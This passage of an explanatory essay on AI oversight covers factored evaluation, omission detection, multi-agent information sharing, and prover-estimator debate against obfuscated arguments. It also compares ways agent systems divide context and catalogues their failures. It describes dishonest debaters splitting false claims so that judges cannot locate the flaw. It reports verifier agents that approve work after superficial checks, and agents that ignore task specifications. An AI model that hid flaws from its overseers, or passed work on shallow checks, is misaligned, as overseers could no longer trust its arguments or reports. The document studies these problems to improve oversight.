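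At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates into one figure. It accepted a claim only if the figure for every step in its tree was above a threshold. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments across 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average.

Judges who saw no evidence were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between "true" and "false", they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. The table shows how well the method did with different settings. *Precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, and *recall* is the share of true claims that were accepted. A percentile of 1 means a step's figure was close to its lowest estimate, and 50 means it was the median estimate.

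| Depth | Percentile of estimates | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30 | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought chose the settings in the first three rows after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%, so those settings would probably do worse on new reviews. The best depth-2 setting accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, and the last setting in the table was hardly better. The experiment doesn't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1, partly because some depth-2 judges had more text to read.

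The best setting relied on the most sceptical judge of each step. Judges disagreed widely, and their average estimates of the chance that a claim was true were mostly above 50% even for false claims, so averaging would have let more false claims through.

### When the rest of the text changes a quotation

Ought then studied the errors at the setting that used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims accepted and twelve true claims rejected. In some of the false acceptances, a short quotation q made the claim S look likely, but the whole review t made it very unlikely:

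P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the critic called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these phrases may well picture teenagers, but the critic meant immature people in their twenties. Other remarks in the review make this clear, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate.

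The second expert had 200 characters to correct the impression. In some cases a 300-character quotation would have been enough, but in others the relevant remarks were spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Quoting one of those remarks may not be enough. To lower a judge's probability for a claim from 60% (odds of 3 to 2 in favour) to 10% (odds of 9 to 1 against), the rest of the review must reduce the odds by a factor of 13.5. If five independent remarks contribute equally to that reduction, each reduces the odds by a factor of about 1.7. Quoting one of them lowers the probability from 60% to about 47%, which leaves the judge undecided.

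Ought proposed letting the second expert make a claim, such as "the activists are in their twenties", and support it with several quotations. Another judge could check that claim separately. This would let someone who had read the whole review convey a conclusion that no single passage supports, but Ought had not tried this when it published the results.

### Noticing that evidence is missing

In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the critic discussed the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The critic was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. None of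 the subclaims connects the excitement to the politics, though together they sound convincing.

A judge who sees one step reads only the evidence that the tree's author selected. To notice that evidence is missing, the judge has to work out what else the claim would need. The second expert couldn't point out the missing evidence either, because the rules allowed only quotations, and no sentence in the review said what the critic was not excited about.

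Language models have trouble finding omissions even when they have all the relevant text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Three models that were very good at finding inserted lines scored 56.9% lower on average at finding omitted ones. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average, which suggests that models find a gap more easily when some text marks it. A real checker doesn't have such markers, since whoever added them would already know what was missing.

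Newer work on medical notes found a partial remedy. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges the transcript of a consultation and a note about it. The researchers had corrected each note against its transcript, then made versions with a single error. The judges scored notes with added or altered content below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design. For notes that left something out, the rate fell to between 50% and 63%, where 50% is chance. Rewording the prompt or taking several votes did not make the judges usefully better at finding omissions in single notes.

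Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one helped. A single prompt that had the model do both flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. A pipeline with separate checks flagged 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7%. Even the single prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. This approach also requires the model to read the whole transcript first, because an instance that sees only one excerpt can't list all the facts the note should contain.

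### Strict step checks reject true claims

Half of the twelve true claims that Ought's method rejected had ambiguous or indirect evidence. A critic might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without calling it that, and a few short quotations may not convey the effect. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

Requiring every step to pass adds to the problem. Suppose an argument has four sound steps, and judges pass each sound step 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all four steps pass only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, so the system rejects about a third of true claims. With ten steps, it accepts only 35% of them. To accept 90% of true four-step arguments, the judges would have to pass each sound step about 97.4% of the time.

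Ought's best setting was stricter still, because a single low estimate could fail a step. The average depth-2 tree received about 32 estimates. If 3% of the estimates for sound steps independently fell below the threshold, only 38% of true claims (0.97³²) would pass, which is close to the observed recall of 42%. Under a rule like this, adding judges makes the system stricter but not necessarily more accurate.

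Ought suggested deeper trees to address both the complicated steps and the indirect evidence. But deeper trees have more steps, and each step is another chance to reject a true claim. A designer who wants to keep the strict rule could send a failed step to a judge with more context instead of treating the failure as final.

### Ten minutes on a shared problem

A worker who is allowed to see everything may still not have time to read it. Ought tested this in its relay programming experiment from September to November 2018. Each player worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone new. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

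The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work. That averages only 72 minutes per problem, so some may have gone unsolved because too few people played, rather than because of the format. Ought did not carefully compare the relay with people working alone. It thought the relay was probably less efficient than working alone for beginners, who might have improved with practice.

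The longest chain had 41 players. An early player made a mistake in one line of code, and it was still there at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which was difficult in ten minutes, so later players kept building on faulty code. In other chains, the notes could grow so long that reading them used up a whole turn. Some players responded by labelling which notes mattered, or by spending their turns tidying the document and writing clear next steps.

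A good next step, such as "write a fast test for whether a number is prime", lets someone contribute without understanding the whole problem. Finding a bug may be harder to split into such steps. Besides affecting the quality of the work, missing context keeps workers from objecting to a task whose purpose they can't see.

### Carrying summaries forward

Summarising a novel raises the same difficulty, because a passage late in the book may make little sense without the earlier ones. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, addressed this by giving each instance a compressed version of what came before. Their system worked as follows:

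1. A program cut the book into passages short enough for the model, a version of GPT-3 that could read 2,048 tokens at once.
2. The model summarised each passage. Its context also contained the summaries of earlier passages, in order, with as many as would fit.
3. The system joined groups of summaries together, and the model summarised each group in the same way, again with earlier summaries at that level in view.
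4. The process continued until one summary covered the whole book.

In early tests, the earlier summaries helped. Including the original text of earlier passages worked less well, because the model's context was too short to use it. Splitting the task also made human supervision affordable, since each example would have cost over 50 times as much to collect if it required reading a whole book.

The final summaries covered important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context. They matched the quality of human summaries for about 5% of books. In its summary of Barack Obama's memoir, a version of the model trained only to imitate human summaries wrote "He introduces Laura" and added that she had breast cancer, without explaining who she was or why she mattered to the story.

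Summaries of earlier passages can help an instance understand the passage it is reading, but the instance still can't predict which details will matter later. Suppose a detective novel mentions a gardener's muddy boots in chapter 1 and reveals their importance in chapter 30. The instance that summarises chapter 1 has no reason to mention the boots, and the instances that combine the summaries never read chapter 1. It could help to have each instance reread its passage alongside the summary of the whole book and report anything important the summary left out.

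### Facts split among the members of a group

In Wu and colleagues' system, a fixed rule determined what each instance received. Instances that can talk might instead ask one another for what they need, but tests suggest they often don't. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced the HiddenBench tasks mentioned earlier, in which the facts every instance has favour a wrong choice.

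In one task, four instances choose between three places to go in an emergency. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire is blocking the supply truck.

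The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two count against the tunnel. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice. Someone judging only the height of the river would have no reason to think it important.

Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single instance that had all the facts. Some of this gap arises because Li and colleagues mostly selected tasks that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only its share, before any discussion. But the selection doesn't explain why discussion closed so little of the gap.

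Further tests with GPT-4.1 on three tasks covered possible ways to improve the discussion. Accuracy rose from 11% after five rounds of discussion to 23% after fifteen, then fell to 13% after twenty. Telling the instances that their information might differ raised accuracy to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Having one of the four instances argue against the others helped GPT-4.1 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%.

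When Li and colleagues had the system add all of each instance's facts to that instance's first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 98%. The instances had therefore failed mostly at bringing out the facts, not at combining them. A short protocol also raised GPT-4.1's accuracy, to 80%, without telling the instances that they had different facts. For two rounds, each instance shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the evidence and voted.

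These tasks are easier to repair than many oversight tasks because each instance has only a few short facts to disclose. A checker who has read a 300-page report can't usefully disclose all of it. An orchestrator can instead ask for particular kinds of fact, such as the corrections affecting other trials requested in the earlier brief. It can also ask for doubts about the leading answer before it asks for verdicts.

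### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

More context would have corrected Ought's judges about the activists, and sharing facts led most groups in Li and colleagues' tests to the right choice. Neither would help with an *obfuscated argument*, in which someone splits the case for a false conclusion into steps. At least one step must be wrong, but nobody involved can work out which, even when they can see the whole argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in the OpenAI team's debates about physics.

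*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take far more computing power than they have. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which to challenge.

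There is also a general method for defending a false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false; otherwise it is the first. The debater can split each of these claims in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

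The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument. Checking every step would distinguish the two cases, but the argument was split to avoid that work.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to stop requiring the opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover Alice, defends an answer. The other, the estimator Bob, only has to give reasonable probabilities:

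1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely the claim is to be true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what remains.

Alice gains if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors, and she gains more when the errors are larger. In the last round, the system gets the evidence from Alice without showing her the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for her to adapt the evidence to her argument.

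Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% probability of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. In the older form of debate, Bob would have had to pick the false subclaim, and he would have had a one in ten chance of getting it right.

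Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this well enough, on average over many questions, with computing power comparable to Alice's. Here "comparable" can mean many times more, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split must produce only a few subclaims.

### Why the argument has to be stable

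Bob could misuse this freedom by doubting everything. An honest Alice can still win if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a one in four chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always changes, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one error is enough. Choosing the wrong study at random gives each favourable study a one in 50 chance of being wrong, so ρ = 50.

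If an argument holds only when every step is right, its ρ equals the number of steps. Ought's rule therefore becomes less stable as its trees get wider. Designers can improve stability by asking for several independent pieces of evidence, so that the conclusion still holds if one of them fails.

When Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol can reject a true claim, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false one. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe this as giving no answer, which they regard as safe but not very useful if many important questions lack stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs, which often depend on every step, could go to a computer proof checker instead. They also corrected the definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

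*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim to examine. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of papers support a claim when there is no majority. She must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks at random from those she says support the claim, he has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a misreported one. If his chance is at least 1/ρ in each round, his chance of catching her over d rounds of splitting is at least 1/ρᵈ, or one in 64 for three rounds with ρ = 4. Repeating the debate raises this chance.

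This guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers. To do substantially better, designers would have to know something about how people judge, such as which kinds of claim they judge reliably.

Both protocols assume that the person's final verdict is correct. That assumption failed when the judges who read about "rich kids" and "slumming brats" misjudged a small, clear claim because they lacked context. A stable argument can survive a few such mistakes, but it offers much less protection if the whole review is ironic, because every judge who sees a single quotation may then make the same mistake.

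## How agent systems divide context, and what they lose

Ought's judges misjudged the activists because they couldn't see the rest of the review. Developers of AI agents risk the same kind of mistake whenever one instance hands part of a job to another. A default setting often determines how much the second instance can read. An orchestrator can start a subagent with a fresh context and a brief, give it a copy of the whole conversation, or put several instances in a shared workspace where they read one another's notes.

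### A fresh context and a brief

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes a subagent that starts with a fresh context as *isolated*. Subagents in its Deep Agents software are isolated by default. An isolated subagent sees the task description but none of the conversation that led to it. The orchestrator receives only the subagent's final message, so the searches and file contents behind that message never enter the orchestrator's context.

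According to Anthropic's documentation, even a Claude Code subagent with a fresh context has its own standing instructions, a set of tools, and basic details such as the directory it is working in. It normally starts in the same directory as the main instance, so a checker that hasn't seen the conversation may still be able to open a file in which the main instance saved its answer. Claude Code can give a subagent a separate copy of the project, but this hides the answer only if the copy doesn't contain it.

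The orchestrator can also choose which files a subagent may open, as in the system described in *Building an internal agent*, where it starts each subagent with a prompt and a list of permitted files. This makes the context partition easy to inspect, because each call records what the subagent could read. But if the orchestrator also produced the work under review, it may leave out the file that would expose its mistake, even without meaning to.

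The brief has to make up for whatever the subagent can't see. *Anthropic*, Willison's (2025) blog post about that company's research system, quotes a passage listing what each subagent needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. In the drug example, the sign convention would belong under output format, but the list wouldn't help if the trials differed in a way the orchestrator hadn't foreseen.

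### A copy of the conversation

A *forked* subagent starts with the orchestrator's history. LangChain's software copies the conversation, removes the request that started the subagent, and adds the task as a new message with a note explaining the subagent's role. If the orchestrator has replaced its older messages with a summary to save space, the fork receives the summary, so both lack the details it left out.

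AI providers can reuse computation when two requests begin with the same text, which can reduce the cost of copying a long conversation. In *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*, Bengre and Curme (2026) of LangChain say that forking can be faster and cheaper than starting a subagent that must reread the same files.

They recommend forks for subagents that continue the orchestrator's work. For example, if the orchestrator has traced an error to one function, a fork can fix it without repeating the investigation. They recommend isolation for reviewers, because the orchestrator's diagnosis could anchor their judgment. They give no measurements, but the experiments on fresh-context review support isolating reviewers, more clearly for rating work than for finding faults.

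In the drug example, suppose the orchestrator has settled the sign convention and read the candidate answer. A fork would inherit both the convention and the figure "1", so it would avoid the second checker's mistake but could repeat the first checker's. If the orchestrator settles the convention before it reads the candidate answer, the designer can avoid this problem by saving the conversation between those two steps and forking the checker from the saved copy. A LangChain fork copies the current state, so the designer would have to add this step.

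### A shared workspace

A PwC guide to coding agents describes teams in which a lead plans the work and specialists carry it out in parallel. All of them can read and update a shared task board and message one another. Each member still has its own context, but other members' updates and messages can enter it throughout the job.

A shared board helps when nobody can predict who will need a fact. The second trial's checker could post the footnote about the correction to the third trial, and the third trial's checker would see it without the orchestrator having to ask. But the board might also show the candidate answer and the second checker's verdict, unless the designer withholds both until every checker has finished.

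Too many posts are also a problem. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of early research agents "distracting each other with excessive updates".

| | Isolated | Forked | Shared workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context at the start | Brief, standing instructions, tools | Orchestrator's conversation or a summary of it, plus the task | Role, task, shared board |
| New information from other instances | None, unless it arrives through shared files | None, unless it arrives through shared files | Posts and messages |
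| What the orchestrator receives | Final message | Final message | Posts and messages |
| Does the third checker know the sign convention? | If the brief includes it | If the orchestrator had settled it | If someone has posted it |
| Does it know the candidate figure? | If the brief or an open file includes it | If the orchestrator had read it | If someone has posted it |

### Cognition's case for sharing everything

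In 2025, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published the post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its first principle, according to the summary *Cognition / Devin*, is to share full agent traces, the records of what an agent has read, decided and done. A subagent that receives only a message about its own task may misinterpret the task because it doesn't know what the other agents have decided.

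Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, which can conflict. Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* retells his example, a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The subagent building the background might produce a world in the style of Super Mario, while the subagent building the bird might produce a photorealistic one. Each has done its task competently, but their styles don't match.

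A longer brief could have specified the style, but the orchestrator would have had to foresee every such choice. Yan also described older coding tools in which a large model wrote instructions for an edit and a small model carried them out. The small model often made the wrong edit because the instructions were slightly ambiguous. Later tools usually had one model decide on the edit and make it. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost as it passes between players.

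These examples involve building parts that have to fit together in a way that reviews don't. If two checkers make different assumptions about a drug trial and reach different figures, their disagreement can reveal an ambiguity that a shared trace would have hidden. Yan's argument applies to checking mainly when a checker needs an earlier decision to understand the work, as with the sign convention.

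### Anthropic's case for separate contexts

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, which Anthropic published the same year, describes a lead agent that plans the research and starts subagents to search different parts of the topic at once. Each subagent has its own context and returns a condensed result. The lead agent then decides whether to start more subagents. Once it has enough information, a separate agent matches the report's claims to sources.

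With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, this system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the companies among its subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Finding one company's directors requires no knowledge of another's, so separating the contexts loses little on this task.

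The comparison doesn't show that separate contexts caused the improvement, because multi-agent systems also use more tokens. Anthropic reports that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. A single agent could also use more tokens, but only until its context filled up.

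Anthropic also said its design was poorly suited to tasks where all the agents need the same context or where the parts of the task depend heavily on one another. It put most coding in this group. Yan was writing mainly about building software and Anthropic mainly about searching for information, so the two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest.

### Their positions in 2026

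The companies' advice has since moved closer together. In April 2026, Cognition referred back to Yan's post, wrote "Today, the landscape is different", and said that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) summarises the new rule as allowing extra agents to research or review, as long as only one agent writes.

Anthropic's later guidance, *Building multi-agent systems*, recommends starting with one agent. It says that teams have spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems and then found that better instructions for a single agent worked as well. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. Anthropic now uses the telephone comparison too, and advises dividing work by the context it needs rather than by type of activity. Under this advice, the agent that writes a feature should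 also write its tests, because it already has the context.

Anthropic makes an exception for a *verification subagent*, which receives the finished work, criteria for success, and tools for testing. This subagent can work with little context because whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on why it was designed that way. In the same guidance, Anthropic warns that a separate code reviewer lacks the context of how the work developed. The exception therefore suits checks with explicit criteria better than judgements about whether a model is safe to deploy.

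The main failure Anthropic reports for these subagents is that the verifier approves the work after running only one or two tests that pass. Anthropic recommends telling the verifier to run every test and to try inputs that should fail, but gives no figures for how many more errors it then catches.

Anthropic and LangChain both sell products related to the agent systems they write about. LangChain sells tools for monitoring agents. Anthropic charges many customers by the token, so it earns more from designs that use more tokens, although its advice to start with one agent goes against that interest. Independent studies are therefore important, but most measure whether agents finish tasks rather than whether they catch errors.

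### How agent teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, catalogued failures in seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts read records of runs and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. A language model then applied these labels to a larger collection, for a total of 1,642 runs.

The table shows how the recorded failures divide among the categories and how many runs had at least one failure in each, as counted by He (2026) in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, from the same collection.

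| Category | Example | Share of failures | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task specification | 44.2% | 58.1% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores another's input | 32.3% | 53.3% |
| Verification | A check is superficial | 23.5% | 55.2% |

The middle category has the most to do with context, but not all of its failures are coherence loss. An agent that doesn't ask for clarification may lack information that more sharing would provide, but more sharing wouldn't help an agent that ignores a message it has already received. The table also doesn't indicate how many failures came from splitting the work, since a single agent can disobey a specification too.

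The verification figures are the most relevant to oversight. More than half the runs had a checking failure, and many of the checkers that ran did only superficial checks. In one of Cemri and colleagues' tests, adding another check raised task success by 15.6%. These findings fit Anthropic's warning about early victory and suggest that a checker needs demanding instructions as well as suitable context.

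*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems in this collection shared an orchestrator and workspace. It studies agents that act for different people and hold private information, and it finds failures with no counterpart in the earlier list, such as an agent never discovering what another can do. It also finds sharper forms of familiar failures, such as a task's scope changing as one agent passes it to another. An outside auditor's agent might face these problems when it asks a developer's agent for evidence.

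### Same budget, different arrangements

To find out when a team does better than one agent, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements with the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. The first version covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, and a later one extended this to 260. The arrangements differ in who can read what:

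- A single agent keeps everything in one context.
- Independent agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised agents report to an orchestrator, which checks their work and can send them out again.
- Decentralised agents read one another's outputs and debate.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

The table shows a single agent's average success rate on each task set and the relative change in that rate with two of the team arrangements.

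| Task set | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did somewhat better on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all task sets and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3%. The figures for software repair and command-line tasks are the least certain, because each combination had only 20 tasks.

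The financial questions divided well. One agent could read regulatory news, another could read company filings, and a third could study the effects on operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step changed what was available for the next. A single agent could make a diorite wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages between agents.

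Kim, Gu and colleagues fixed the total computing budget, so each team member had less computing power than a single agent would have had. Anthropic let its team of research agents use more computing power than the single agent it was compared with. The results are compatible because Kim, Gu and colleagues tested whether a team is a better use of a given budget, while Anthropic tested whether its team gave better answers with a larger budget.

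They also found that teams rarely helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule correctly predicted the result for 94% of the model and task combinations from the two task sets added later. But the term for this rule in their statistical model was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for having only six task sets. They also tested 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a newer model may pass 45% on tasks where a team helped those models.

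### What "17 times the errors" means

The study's best-known figures concern *error amplification*. Independent agents have a factor of 17.2 and centralised ones 4.4, which sounds as though independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. The factor instead estimates how much extra computation comes from failures of coordination. A simpler measure divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's, which can be worked out from the average success rates:

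| Arrangement | Average success | Amplification factor | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, and the other teams did about as well as a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's ranges from about 1.1 to 1.3, a little higher than their averages imply. The larger factor is also hard to interpret for independent agents, because they don't communicate and the researchers counted no coordination failures among them. In the statistical model, the factor had no significant effect of its own on success.

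The weak results for independent agents don't count against blind voting either, because the aggregator here took no vote.

In a further analysis, more relevant to checking, the researchers counted *context omissions*, in which an agent fails to use something already established that it needs for the current step. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline, 24.1% with independent agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator. Contradictions also fell with an orchestrator, from between 12.3% and 18.7% to 9.1%. An orchestrator that reads every report can notice when two of them conflict, even if none of the agents has the full picture. Yet centralised teams completed no more tasks than single agents on average. The checking may have been worthwhile in itself, but it used part of the budget for doing the work.

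### How many findings reach the top

An orchestrator can compare only what its subagents pass on. The paper by He models how much of the information gathered at the bottom of an agent hierarchy reaches the final answer, and how much the hierarchy protects the top agent's context from errors.

Suppose a task requires N findings, such as facts from documents or test results. With one *tier*, a single agent reads all of them and writes the answer. With two tiers, subagents each read a share and write summaries, and an orchestrator reads the summaries. With k tiers, each agent handles b = N^(1/k) items. For example, two tiers would split 100 findings among ten subagents, with ten findings each.

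He assumes that an agent with b items carries any one of them forward with probability

r(b) = C × b^(−δ).

C is the chance that a single item survives one summary, and δ describes how quickly that chance falls as the context gets more crowded. From published records of AI research agents, He estimates C = 0.571 and δ = 0.34. A finding must survive k summaries to reach the top, and the probability that it does is C^k × b^(−δk). Since b^k = N, this equals C^k × N^(−δ), and multiplying by N gives the expected number of findings that reach the top.

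A team also has to understand its briefs. If m is the chance that a subagent does what its brief asked, a hierarchy of k tiers loses a further factor of m for each tier after the first:

findings that reach the top = C^k × m^(k−1) × N^0.66, with m = 0.939.

Splitting the work doesn't change the last term, N^0.66. Each subagent loses fewer findings because its context is less crowded, but the orchestrator then loses some of the rest, and the two crowding effects multiply to exactly the loss a single agent would have. Splitting also adds losses from an extra summary and an extra brief, so in this model it can never increase the number of findings that reach the top level.

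For N = 100, N^0.66 is about 20.9. One tier delivers 0.571 × 20.9 = 11.9 findings. Two tiers deliver 0.571² × 0.939 × 20.9 = 6.4, which is 46% fewer.

### What the extra tier protects

The advantage of a hierarchy is that the top context takes in fewer items. A subagent's context disappears when it finishes, but the orchestrator's lasts for the whole task, so an error in it can affect everything that follows. If each item has a 2% chance of being wrong, a single agent that reads 100 items has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of reading no errors. An orchestrator that reads ten summaries has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰).

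He combines the two effects by multiplying them, which gives the expected number of findings delivered with a clean context:

| Tiers | Findings that reach the top | Top context clean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

Two tiers are best here, but for 100 findings, one tier is better if fewer than about 0.7% of items are wrong. The best number of tiers grows very slowly with the size of the task. At a 2% error rate, three tiers are best for 10,000 findings and four for a million.

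The 82% also assumes, generously, that a summary of ten items is no more likely to be wrong than a single item. By He's formula, each subagent carries forward about 2.6 of its ten items. If wrong items are carried forward as often as right ones, the orchestrator receives about 26 original items through the ten summaries, and the probability that its context has no errors is 0.98²⁶, or 59%. That is still much better than 13%. But the contamination experiments with chains of agents showed that errors can spread very easily through handoffs, so a designer can't assume that an error disappears when the context where it arose is discarded.

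### The cost in tokens

A hierarchy can also use fewer tokens. In records of coding agents, He found that the tokens a single agent reads grow roughly as the number of rounds to the power 1.39, because the agent keeps rereading its growing history. Under He's formula for token use, two tiers need a little less than half as many tokens as one for 100 findings. Yet a single agent with that smaller budget could read about 59 items and deliver 8.4 findings, more than the two-tier team's 6.4. With equal token budgets, two tiers start to deliver more than a single agent only at about 403 findings.

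Agents started a subagent in 7.8% of 7,244 working sessions with two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. They mostly delegated early, and doubling the material already read lowered the odds of delegating in the next round by about 3%. If agents that review work do the same, they will tend to divide the context before they have learned which facts matter to more than one part.

### How far to trust the constants

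C comes from one kind of step, in which a search tool returned a numbered list of results. He counted a result as carried forward if the agent's next turn mentioned its address or the distinctive words of its title, so an agent that sensibly dropped an irrelevant result counted as losing a finding. Results were carried forward in 57.1% of the 550 cases with a single result. A subagent's report to an orchestrator is quite different from a search result, and the figure for reports could be much higher or lower.

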